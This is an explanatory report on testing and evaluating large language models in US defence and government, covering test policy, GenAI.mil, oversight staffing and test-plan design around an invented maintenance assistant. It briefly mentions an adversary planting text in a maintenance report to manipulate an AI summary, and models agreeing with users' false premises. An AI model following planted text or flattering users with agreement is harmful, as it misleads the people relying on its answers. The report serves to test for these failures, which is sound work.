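# Testing and Evaluating Large Language Models for Defence and Government Use

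## What test and evaluation is, and why language models are hard to test

Test and evaluation means trying a system to gather evidence about it, then judging from that evidence whether the system is fit for its purpose. Testing might show that a software assistant answered 87 of 100 questions correctly. Evaluation means deciding whether that score is high enough. It may be high enough for looking up part numbers but far too low for looking up the torque on a wheel nut.

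Armed forces built organisations, rules and a vocabulary for testing and evaluating aircraft, radars and radios long before they needed to test large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to written requests. They now have to apply all of it to these models. The US Department of Defense offers several of them to its staff through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had more than 2 million users in one week, according to an official cited by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

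### Developmental and operational testing

Defence organisations split testing into two broad kinds. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical users do realistic tasks with the system under realistic conditions. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Department of Defense, ties developmental testing to whether the system can meet its design requirements. According to a chapter on the Air Force in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing of aircraft centres on safety of flight, and operational testing on tactics and operating concepts. Developmental testers also test components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, long before there is a whole aircraft to fly.

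The same split applies to software, such as a hypothetical assistant that answers mechanics' questions from equipment manuals and summarises maintenance reports. A developmental tester might check that it replies within five seconds and that every page it cites exists. An operational tester would give it to mechanics repairing real vehicles on a night shift and check whether the repairs were correct.

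The programme office, the team responsible for buying the system, runs developmental testing with the contractor and government test centres. Separate agencies within the armed services run operational testing, overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post that Congress created in 1983 and that reports to the Secretary of Defense. US law, as set out in the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998), requires the director to give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The director's present policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), covers systems bought through non-standard routes as well as the ordinary one. A companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

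The operational tester is independent of the programme because a bad result threatens the programme manager's budget and schedule. Even without that pressure, developers tend to try the system the way they meant people to use it, and they may never type the clumsy, incomplete question that a tired mechanic types on a night shift.

Independence also limits which test methods can be used, though, and for AI the limits are fairly severe. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A method that needs the training data, or access to the model's internal workings, is of little use to a government tester who has neither.

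Operational testers judge a system on its effectiveness, suitability and survivability. DOT&E's *Mission Focused Evaluation* defines operational effectiveness as the overall ability of a system to support success in a mission when representative operators use it in the intended environment. This definition covers the operators and any supporting systems as well as the product itself, so a product can meet all its written requirements and still be ineffective. Operational suitability concerns whether a force can keep the system in satisfactory use, which depends on its reliability, maintenance and training needs, safety, and compatibility with other equipment. Survivability is the ability to keep working under hostile action, including cyberattack.

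The maintenance assistant would be effective if mechanics completed more repairs correctly with it than without it. It would be unsuitable if it failed whenever the workshop's connection slowed down, or if nobody was responsible for loading new editions of the manuals. Survivability applies even to a program that looks things up, because an adversary who could plant a sentence in a maintenance report might be able to manipulate the summary that a commander reads.

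The office that oversees these judgements has been shrinking. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that staff cuts let weapon systems reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The department has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. Its officials say the cuts to the office will save money, while critics quoted by Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, expect costly mistakes. These findings and complaints concern weapons, but the same office writes the operational test policy for AI.

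### The model and the system around it

The two-part division says when testing happens and who does it. It gives little help with a further difficulty, which is that an AI product has a trained model at its core and a good deal of ordinary software around it, and either can be at fault. In May 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Department of Defense office responsible for the adoption of AI, published test frameworks that separate four kinds of testing. The CDAO (2024) announcement describes them as follows:

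- Model testing examines the AI model itself, with its data and algorithms. Testers look at the integrity of the data, at bias, at resilience, and at drift, meaning a change in performance over time.
- Systems integration testing examines the model inside the larger system, for functionality, reliability, compatibility and security.
- Human-systems integration testing examines how people work with the AI: how far they trust it, how much mental effort it costs them, how much of its working they can see.
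- Operational testing examines performance in real-world scenarios, and asks the old questions about effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

The last of these is operational testing in the established sense. Developmental testers are responsible for much of the rest, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for them, includes a section on the CDAO frameworks.

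The maintenance assistant shows why the separation matters. Suppose testers write 200 questions and give the model the correct manual page with each one. The model answers 192 correctly, or 96%, so on this evidence it is good.

In service, however, a document search chooses the page the model reads. Suppose the search finds the correct page for 150 of the 200 questions, and for the other 50 it returns a page about a similar vehicle or from an edition that the army has withdrawn. On the 150, the model is still 96% accurate and gets 144 right. On the 50, it gets perhaps 3 right, where the old figure happens to match the new one. The total is 147 out of 200, or 73.5%. In most of the additional errors, the model accurately reports what the wrong page says and cites it, so these answers look exactly like the correct ones.

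A perfect model would add only 6 correct answers on the 150 and leave the other 50 much as they were, for a total of 153, or 76.5%. A perfect search with the existing model would bring the total back to 192. A programme that ran only the model test would have had no reason to examine the search, and might well have spent its money on a better model.

The 73.5% figure also does not measure how much harm the wrong answers cause. Mechanics may catch many of the wrong pages if the screen shows the edition and vehicle type beside each answer, but they probably will not if it shows only a confidently worded answer. In its briefing slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, CDAO reports a similar lesson from its own support to programmes, which is that generative AI has made it even more vital to evaluate the human and the AI as a unit.

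The tools do not yet reflect that lesson. The same slides present JATIC, a shared library of test software that covers only model testing, beginning with programs that classify images or detect objects in them. CDAO sensibly chose this scope because such tools can serve many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular job. But model testing, the easiest kind to automate and share, is also the kind that would have given the maintenance assistant its 96%.

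### What a language model does

A large language model is a program with adjustable numerical values, often many billions of them. Its developers set these values by training the program on an enormous body of text, adjusting the values step by step so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Current models can also use other software, for instance to search documents or run code.

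The basic procedure does not check statements against the world. DefenseScoop (2025), in its account of the GenAI.mil launch, describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always accurate". For a tester, convincing output is as troublesome as inaccurate output, because a wrong paragraph can read as well as a right one, whereas a radar failure is usually obvious.

Governments use these models for work that consists largely of reading and writing. Five uses are typical:

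1. Drafting letters, briefings and reports. Pentagon officials have spoken of generating reports to Congress this way, as Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, recounted.
2. Organising findings from many documents. When CDAO hired the company Scale AI in 2024 to develop ways of testing language models, the example the company gave to DefenseScoop (2024) was sorting the findings of after-action reports, the accounts that units write once an exercise or operation is over.
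3. Answering staff questions from regulations or technical manuals, as the maintenance assistant does.
4. Writing and checking software code.
5. Summarising intelligence reporting for analysts and commanders.

An editor can fix a mistake in a draft letter in a minute, but a mistake in an intelligence summary may go unnoticed because commanders rely on summaries when they have no time to read the originals.

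### Where older test habits fail

According to CDAO's slides, the characteristics of AI make existing testing difficulties worse. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office goes further and warns that traditional test design may be insufficient for systems that learn from data. The stronger view seems right for language models, though some of the properties that make them hard to test are less new than they first appear.

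Variation between runs is a familiar problem in testing. Because a language model selects each token from a set of probabilities, usually with some deliberate randomness, the same question can produce different answers. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in a server's arithmetic can change which token is selected when the probabilities are close. Suppose a model gives mechanics the correct torque figure nine times in ten. A tester who asks once will most likely see no fault, but a thousand mechanics asking the same question will receive about a hundred wrong figures. A single correct answer shows that the model can answer correctly, but not how often it will. Missiles and human crews also vary, and testers have always dealt with that by repeating trials.

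Free-text input is harder to deal with. A radar tester can describe most of what matters with a few quantities, such as range, altitude and target size, measure performance at chosen points, and use physics to estimate it in between. Similarly, engineers who know how an aircraft handles at 300 knots and at 400 can use aerodynamics to predict a good deal about how it handles at 350. The research and engineering office says that comprehensive testing of a system with a great many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance well enough to interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, and that machine learning lacks the underlying theory to let them do so. A mechanic may ask for "front hub nut torque", or ask how tight the big nut goes, or misspell the part and name the wrong vehicle. An assistant that handles the first two wordings will often handle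 the third, but no theory guarantees it, so success on test questions does not guarantee success on the questions people will actually type.

Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two competent sergeants would summarise the same ten maintenance reports differently, and both summaries could be good. The tester therefore has to score answers by judgement, which can introduce errors. Programmes seldom get the scoring right at first, and CDAO tells testers that the metrics they start with will not be the correct ones for the system.

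Language models are also hard to test because they have so many uses. An altimeter measures altitude, and its specification can state how accurately it must do so. One person may use the same language model to draft a memo, explain a regulation and write code, and can start using it for something new without telling anyone. A good result on one task is weak evidence about another, so the tester has no obvious list of what to test.

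Suppliers may keep their training data secret, which makes their models harder to test. If a model was trained on a public manual and a published set of questions and answers about it, the model may reproduce those answers and do much worse on fresh questions. A tester who cannot inspect the training data cannot rule this out, so a high score may overstate the system's ability. CDAO says it is critical to keep test data separate from training data, even where a programme controls both. It warns that testers will almost certainly get this wrong the first time and advises them to save some data for later.

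Finally, the model may not stay in place for long. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that a custom version of ChatGPT would follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added it on August 31, along with Grok. The new models became available to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The National Research Council observed in 1998 that many officials saw operational testing as a final series of events, after which a system went into production, returned to development or was cancelled. If a supplier may replace a model within months, a test run this way can finish after the tested version is gone.

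## Adequate testing: what the rules require and what they leave open

A tester has to decide how much testing is enough, and may have only a few months before the supplier replaces the model. That depends on the decision the results have to support. Suppose all 200 questions in the maintenance assistant's test concern trucks. A good score might justify letting a truck workshop use the assistant, but the officer in charge of a tank workshop would learn very little from it.

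US rules treat adequacy as a judgement. The law leaves the reasoning behind DOT&E's opinion on a test to the office's director. DoD Manual 5000.101, which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, directs the services' operational test agencies to define their own adequacy criteria. Its examples include how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment in which the system will work.

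### A manual that leaves out generative AI

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, so an operational tester could not use it as a rulebook for the maintenance assistant. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples already labelled with the right answer, and its standard measures suit that kind of system. For instance, it defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a dataset. A tester can count how often an image classifier calls a truck a tank, but can't use a similar count to judge a summary that gets every fact right and omits the one that matters. The glossary does define hallucination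 (content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source), and test plans must allow for it, but there was evidently no settled procedure for the manual to set out.

Programmes outside the manual are also exempt from some useful duties. The manual requires programme managers to get testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and to set in advance the criteria that will trigger further testing once the system is in service. Extending the manual unchanged to language models would not have been simple either, because buyers of a commercial chatbot would probably struggle to obtain the training data.

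Despite the exclusion, the parent policy on operational testing, DoD Instruction 5000.98, still applies to language-model systems that the department buys through the routes the policy covers. Testers must judge each system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, but they have no AI-specific procedure for doing so.

The department does not appear to have revised the manual. In July 2026, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still listed the December 2024 policies. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no change to the parent instruction as of June, although it does not track the AI manual separately. A revision may be coming. In March, DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals", but the director's introduction sets no date.

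### Rules that partly fill the gap

Congress has ordered the department to write an assessment framework of its own. The order is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law, and its text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), sets four dates:

- By June 1, 2026, the Secretary of Defense sets up a team from across the department, under the head of CDAO, to oversee the assessment of AI models.
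- By January 1, 2027, the Secretary names organisations to lead on particular applications of AI, with CDAO taking business systems.
- By June 1, 2027, the team completes a standard framework that includes performance standards, test procedures and security requirements.
- By January 1, 2028, the department finishes assessing all its major AI systems against that framework.

It is not publicly clear whether the department met the June 2026 date. The Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, so no briefing is due on a step the department never completes.

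The definition of a major system matters more than the dates. A major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, support military operations or departmental functions, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. If 450 mechanics use the maintenance assistant, it is not a major system, however dangerous its errors. With 600 users it may qualify, depending on what it connects to. The definition covers a system's reach and the damage from a security breach, but not the damage a wrong answer could do, so a small tool with hazardous errors can fall outside the compulsory assessments. However, the team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, and it could use that duty to cover such tools.

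The framework must include procedures for reusing assessments by other government agencies. Reuse could save a lot of work in assessing a commercial model that many agencies buy. It would save less in assessing the document search, manuals and users around the model, because these differ between agencies.

Sections 6602 and 6603 of the same law concern the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 6603 calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI. The standards must cover performance, efficacy, safety and qualities such as fairness and lawfulness. Section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information and AI officers to identify widely used AI systems that agencies could adapt from one another. Lawfare, a legal-analysis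 publication, adds that section 6602 requires each agency to track the efficacy and safety of the AI it buys or builds. The Research Service's summary gives no deadline for either section.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, supervises civil agencies. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), OMB issued two memoranda on using and buying AI after President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. One of them, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies that cannot see the model or its data must test it from outside, for example by sending it questions and observing the answers. Agencies had a year to adopt the memorandum's practices, and their chief AI officers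 can grant waivers. It is unclear how many met the April 2026 deadline. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

M-25-21 has the better trigger of the two American rules. If a civil fire service's mechanics used the maintenance assistant to look up brake settings for fire engines, the assistant would probably be high-impact, even if only 20 mechanics used it. It probably would not be if they used it only to look up part numbers for an order form.

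Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It sets requirements across the life of an AI system, from planning and data through verification to use, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers accountable for responsible AI. It is a standing rule for projects, with no equivalent of the American timetable for assessing major systems already in service. It does not specify how much testing is required either.

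### What security authorisation establishes

Language models reached most of the Department of Defense's staff before any of the framework's deadlines fell due. They were cleared for use on GenAI.mil through security authorisation, which is official permission to run a system on a network with data of a given sensitivity. The department grades cloud services by Impact Level. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini have cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for environments that handle sensitive, non-public but unclassified data. ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

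The clearance means that officials accept the risk of putting that kind of data into that environment. To decide this, they examine, for example, who can log in and how the operator encrypts the data and would detect an intruder. A mechanic can therefore paste an unclassified maintenance report into the assistant without sending it somewhere it isn't allowed.

None of this affects whether the assistant's summary is correct. An assistant loaded with a withdrawn edition of the manual could protect every page and still give the wrong torque value. Absence from the portal doesn't indicate poor answers either. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company and the department disagreed over contract terms, as Vincent reported, not because of a test result.

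Security testing and operational evaluation overlap on survivability. DOT&E plans to use data from the department's security certification process in its operational assessments. This is sensible as long as nobody treats a system's resistance to intrusion as evidence that it gives correct torque figures.

The usual public sources contain little information about the quality of the portal's answers. DOT&E's latest annual report covers a fiscal year that ended before GenAI.mil opened. GAO notes that the department is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies must file. Officials may well have tested the answers internally, but a unit commander without access to those tests has only the clearance to rely on, and it does not establish whether the assistant is fit for the workshop.

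Security rules have also moved faster than those for operational testing of generative AI, where testers have been waiting for procedures since December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1521 of the defence law imposes timelines on the officials who authorise cloud services. In February, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) set out new procedures for developmental testing against cyberattack.

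### Who is left to do the testing

CDAO, which leads the work on the framework, is short of the staff it will need to write and apply it. CDAO officials told auditors that its Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). By February the division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026).

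The restructuring followed CDAO's move in August 2025 from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to the research and engineering office. CDAO's Andrew Mapes described the effect of the change differently in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had freed his colleagues to carry out the AI strategy much more quickly. Both accounts may be right, since an organisation can speed up delivery even if its assessment staff does not grow.

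The department's main forum for coordinating responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The forum has resumed but still has no charter. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write one and to deal with the staffing shortage.

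GAO also surveyed 10 components of the department about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes. Officials had counted 378 uses by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalising from the 10 it surveyed. But the responses show that some programmes had chosen a use for AI without settling who would monitor its outputs.

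DOT&E's losses were larger. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, a fall of 76%. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so DOT&E lost somewhat fewer staff than posts. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) confirms 30 posts in June 2025 and shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The units it lists for May 2025 had only 89 posts in total. The other 37 probably belonged to units that the cut abolished.

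The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell too, from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or ended, but the number per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to about 3.8. Scanlon reported that one of the two directorates that disappeared had handled policy and emerging technologies. That loss matters for language models because updating the AI manual is policy work on an emerging technology. The cut also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the department's raw test data. The remaining staff lost access to that data for roughly two months, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

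### Fielding first or testing first

Hegseth's Artificial Intelligence Strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. As GAO describes it, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sets new timelines for developing AI. It also directs the department to measure what new AI does for the mission, so its supporters still see a role for evidence, though they expect to gather much of it after fielding.

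They first argue that while testers work, staff go without a useful tool and rivals may not wait. Scanlon quoted a speech in which Hegseth said of weapons buying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Officials can also point to time saved. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, credits AI with drastically cutting the time it takes to write reports that Congress requires, according to Fortune (2026), and there were about 1,400 such reports in 2020. Delay does real harm, but how much depends on how well the tool works, which a test would establish. Drafting with AI saves time overall only if it saves more time than people spend finding and correcting errors.

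Supporters of early fielding also argue that users find faults no test team would think of. This is their best point, since testers cannot predict everything mechanics will type. Even GAO, which has often criticised rushed fielding, recommended in December 2025 that the department test iteratively and take continuing input from users. But users report only the errors they notice. In the test described earlier, the maintenance assistant got 53 of 200 questions wrong, most of them by accurately quoting the wrong page. If mechanics recognised and reported one error in ten, the programme office would receive about five complaints per 200 questions. The assistant would seem right more than 97% of the time if the office relied on those complaints alone, but the true figure is 73.5%.

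Early fielding also makes sense only if mistakes are easy to undo. Mistakes in a draft letter that somebody will read before signing usually are. But mechanics may apply a wrong torque figure to a hundred wheels before one comes loose, and they would still have to retighten the nuts after the software was withdrawn.

Finally, the department has to collect what users learn and act on it. This is a form of testing, and it needs staff much as a test range does. The staffing figures and the uncertainty about monitoring in GAO's survey both count against the assumption that it will do so. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases, when their use of AI had reportedly more than doubled in a year.

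The case for testing before fielding rests largely on the history of weapons. Congress created DOT&E after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. Faults cost less to fix before troops receive a system, and an independent tester has less reason to hide them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials used the argument about independence to oppose the 2025 cuts, but acknowledged that the cuts could speed up fielding.

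A supplier can correct software overnight, so a supporter of speed can argue that rifles are a poor guide to it. But the correction won't undo repairs or decisions people have already made with the software. The supporter can also argue that GAO's warning about the cuts concerned a risk, and that its audit, as Scanlon noted, identified no fielded weapon with a hidden fault. This argument is weaker than it looks because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults to report.

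A more serious problem with requiring testing before fielding is timing. The approach depends on tests finishing before the model changes and on their results predicting performance in use. The department's own manual describes operational test procedures for generative AI as immature. A rule that forbade fielding until those procedures matured would have kept every language model off the network since 2024, including those that only help write letters.

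An incomplete test can still be useful. In about a week, two testers could put 200 questions to the maintenance assistant with its document search switched on. They would learn that about a quarter of the answers were wrong and that the search caused most of the errors. For a workshop tool, a week's delay would do less harm than fielding it in that state.

The two positions conflict less if each is applied to the uses it suits. If users will notice an error and can easily undo it, early fielding with good records of complaints is a reasonable way to learn. Someone should test first, even if only roughly, when errors are hard to see or do lasting harm. M-25-21 similarly distinguishes uses by their consequences, and section 1533 requires the new team to set levels of assessment by the risk of the use. This distinction is hard to apply to a portal such as GenAI.mil, because users can ask for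 a thank-you letter and ask about brake pressure in the same chat window. Before anyone can decide which approach applies, someone has to write down who will use the system, for which tasks, and what happens when it is wrong.

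## Intended use and operating conditions: designing the test plan

This kind of written record is called a statement of intended use, and it also covers the data the system will handle. American policy already requires something similar. The military's ethical principles for AI, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses.

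The statement for the maintenance assistant, an invented system, could be short. Mechanics and supervisors in one army brigade's workshops may use it to look up part numbers, find repair instructions in current manuals and summarise maintenance reports. They must open the cited page before acting on a repair instruction. They must not use it to diagnose faults or to decide whether a vehicle is safe to drive. Without that exclusion, the tester would also have to test diagnosis, because mechanics would try it.

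The statement also defines the system under test as the model together with its instructions, document search, filters, screen and users. This is easy to overlook. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), a university partnership that does research for the Department of Defense, acknowledged that its own framework for automated testing conflated a language model with a system built on one.

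### From the decision to the pass mark

A test plan starts from the decision it has to inform. The guidebook recommends a table, the Integrated Decision Support Key, that lists the decisions ahead of a programme and the test data each one needs. In the invented case, the brigade's maintenance commander can allow the assistant for all its stated tasks, allow it only for part numbers, or keep it out of the workshops. The second option requires a separate score for each task, because an overall score of 92% could hide a poor result on repair instructions.

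The tester next asks what an error would do in each task. A mechanic usually notices a wrong part number when the part doesn't fit, and the mistake delays the repair by a few days. A wrong torque figure can leave a wheel loose, and a summary that omits a brake fault can put a dangerous vehicle back on the road. Some questions have no valid answer, perhaps because the manual gives no torque for a particular bolt. Inventing a figure in such a case is as dangerous as misreading one.

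The measures have to reflect these consequences. According to the Department of Defense, programmes commonly go wrong by setting model specifications that don't match what the mission needs. Its example is a hypothetical detector that samples the air and uses machine learning to recognise a chemical attack. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and false alarms will rise, possibly until the detector is unusable. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and one sample a minute, there would be about 14 false alarms a day. Similarly, a contract that rewarded the maintenance assistant for answering as many questions as possible would lead it to answer even when the manual doesn't contain the answer.

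The next step is to set the pass threshold, the lowest score that would justify a given decision. Suppose the workshops ask 1,000 repair questions a month, the commander will tolerate two wrong instructions a month reaching a vehicle, and mechanics catch nine in ten wrong instructions by opening the cited page. The assistant can then give 20 wrong answers a month, of which mechanics catch 18, so the threshold is 98%. In general, the required accuracy is 1 − *T* / (*N* × (1 − *c*)), where *N* is the number of questions, *T* is the number of errors the commander tolerates and *c* is the share of errors that users catch. If mechanics catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to 99.6%. Because the threshold depends on the assumed catch rate, somebody has to check that rate by watching mechanics work.

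The Department of Defense advises against comparative requirements, such as asking that the assistant be "as good as an experienced mechanic", although they are more natural to write. They don't specify whether the system must match the best person or the average one, or whether it must do so at its peak or on an ordinary day. People's performance also varies widely on the tasks that AI tends to take over. A testable requirement specifies the task, the conditions, the measure and the score required. It must also be practical to test. A requirement of 99.99% accuracy is clear, but confirming it would take tens of thousands of questions.

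The commander should set the thresholds before anyone sees the results. If the assistant scores 94% on repair instructions and no threshold exists, people who have spent a year on the project will find reasons why 94% is enough.

The guidebook warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can interfere with machine-learning development, which proceeds by repeatedly trying and measuring models. It also expects that fuller knowledge of a system's performance will sometimes justify accepting a shortfall on one requirement in return for a surplus on another. Both points are fair, but neither requires a commander to choose a threshold after the test. Developers can keep changing their internal measures during development, provided that the commander's thresholds are in place before the test that informs the decision. The plan can also state in advance which trades are acceptable. For example,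 faster replies might make up for a few more wrong part numbers, but good performance elsewhere cannot make up for an error that leaves a wheel nut loose.

The whole plan fits in a short table.

| Part of the plan | Invented maintenance assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow all stated tasks, allow part numbers only, or withhold |
| Users | Mechanics and supervisors in one brigade's workshops |
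| Factor 1: question type | Part number; repair instruction; report summary; question with no valid answer |
| Factor 2: document length | Under 10 pages; 10 to 99; 100 to 499; 500 or more |
| Factor 3: document quality | Digital text; clean scan; poor scan; mixture |
| Factor 4: user expertise | Trainee; junior mechanic; senior mechanic; supervisor |
| Factor 5: equipment family | Trucks; tanks; generators; cranes |
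| Threshold, part numbers | 90% correct |
| Threshold, repair instructions | 98% correct, with every warning on the manual page |
| Threshold, report summaries | 95% include every safety fault in the reports |
| Threshold, no valid answer | 95% decline to answer or correct the user's mistake |
| Data | 400 new questions, 100 of each type, kept from the developers |
| Runs | Three per question, or 1,200 answers |

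If the system passes on part numbers but fails on repair instructions, the evidence supports permitting its use only for part numbers. The 400 questions cannot cover all 1,024 combinations of the five factors, so the tester has to choose which to include. The tester also needs statistics to determine how much the 1,200 answers prove.

### Choosing the conditions

A factor is a condition that a test varies, and its levels are the values it takes. The tester could have picked dozens of other factors for the table. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) surveys them. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, assumes a system that answers from a fixed collection of documents, as the maintenance assistant does.

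O'Brien draws her factors from published research and sorts them into five categories: the users, their tasks, the documents, the system and its answers. She does not rank them by measured effect, although her subtitle refers to the factors "that matter most". She notes that even a simple system has more factors than anyone can test, and leaves evaluators to set priorities according to operating conditions, stakeholders' needs and resources. The survey is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence that, say, scan quality matters more than user experience.

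Users' experience and available time affect what they type. A senior mechanic may use an abbreviation understood only in that workshop, while a trainee may not know the name of the part. The plan therefore has people at each level of expertise write questions in their own words. To measure the effect of spelling mistakes, O'Brien suggests using pairs of questions that are identical except for the mistake, so that it is the only likely cause of a difference in scores.

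She also proposes four kinds of prompt to test whether a system will disagree with its user: one where the correct answer is "no", one that contains a false assumption, one that depends on a negation such as "except", and one that the documents don't answer. Language models need these tests because part of their training rewards answers that people like, and people like agreement. Suppose a mechanic asks, "If the front hub nut takes 300 newton metres, what does the rear one take?", and the manual gives 400 for the front. An assistant that gives the correct rear figure without correcting the front one leaves the mechanic with a loose front wheel. The studies O'Brien cites on this tendency date from 2023 and 2024, so a tester should check how strong it is in the current model instead of assuming the old results still hold.

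Documents can also cause problems, for example when a manual puts a torque value in a diagram or qualifies it in a footnote that a page break separates from the main text. O'Brien suggests adding distractors to the test collection, such as obsolete documents or similar ones from another organisation. This matters for the assistant because its search had already returned pages from withdrawn editions in the 200-question test. If the collection contained only current manuals, the search could not make that mistake and the score would be too high.

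The system should stay fixed during a test, because small changes to the software can noticeably affect its performance. Testers can then repeat the test after an update and compare the results.

O'Brien's last category is the answers. They are what a test measures, but the kind of answer required also affects difficulty. A question that the assistant can answer from a single page is easier than one that requires combining two contradictory documents. Variation among good summaries is harmless, but it is a concern when repeated runs of the same question produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers.

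### What access and timing allow

Testers often can't ask a model as many questions as they like, whenever they like, although the plan so far assumes they can. They may also know little about the model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) classifies purchases by these two limits.

Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, they have the training data, the code and the model's weights, which are the numerical values learned in training. A government that develops its own model has this level of access. Testers have grey-box access when a department fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on the department's own data. They can see the fine-tuning material but not the original training. With black-box access, they have an unmodified commercial model and see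 only its inputs and outputs.

Testing can be continuous, periodic or one-time. Continuous testing runs throughout the system's life. Periodic testing, as the team defines it, starts at fine-tuning, and testers have no access during the original development. In one-time testing, testers judge only the finished product. The three schedules and three grades of access make nine combinations, and the team works through three of them.

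In the white-box case, a department builds and continuously tests software that reads free-text records of financial transactions. The language model finds the people and organisations in the records and the relationships between them. Separate components work out which names refer to the same person and draw a network of the relationships. Testers can check whether the model finds indirect relationships spread over several records, and whether it can process a million or more records in a reasonable time. In principle, they can also trace an error to the training data. But nobody can read the model's billions of weights as reasons, so even testers with complete access may not be able to tell why it linked two particular people. Testing the model also won't establish whether the final network is right, because another component may have merged two people who share a name.

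The grey-box case concerns an application that fills in internal forms from staff records and answers to questions. The department fine-tunes a model from elsewhere in its agency and has paid for retraining every six months, so testing is periodic. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest submitting the same employee's performance report several times to see whether the application extracts the same name and manager's feedback each time. They would also vary the text from 50 to 2,000 words, much as the maintenance plan varies document length. After each retraining, testers compare accuracy on old and new data sources. They cannot find out what data the original model was trained on. If the application describes men and women differently in appraisals, testers can detect the pattern and search the fine-tuning data for a cause. If they find none, the original training is the likely source, but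 they cannot confirm it.

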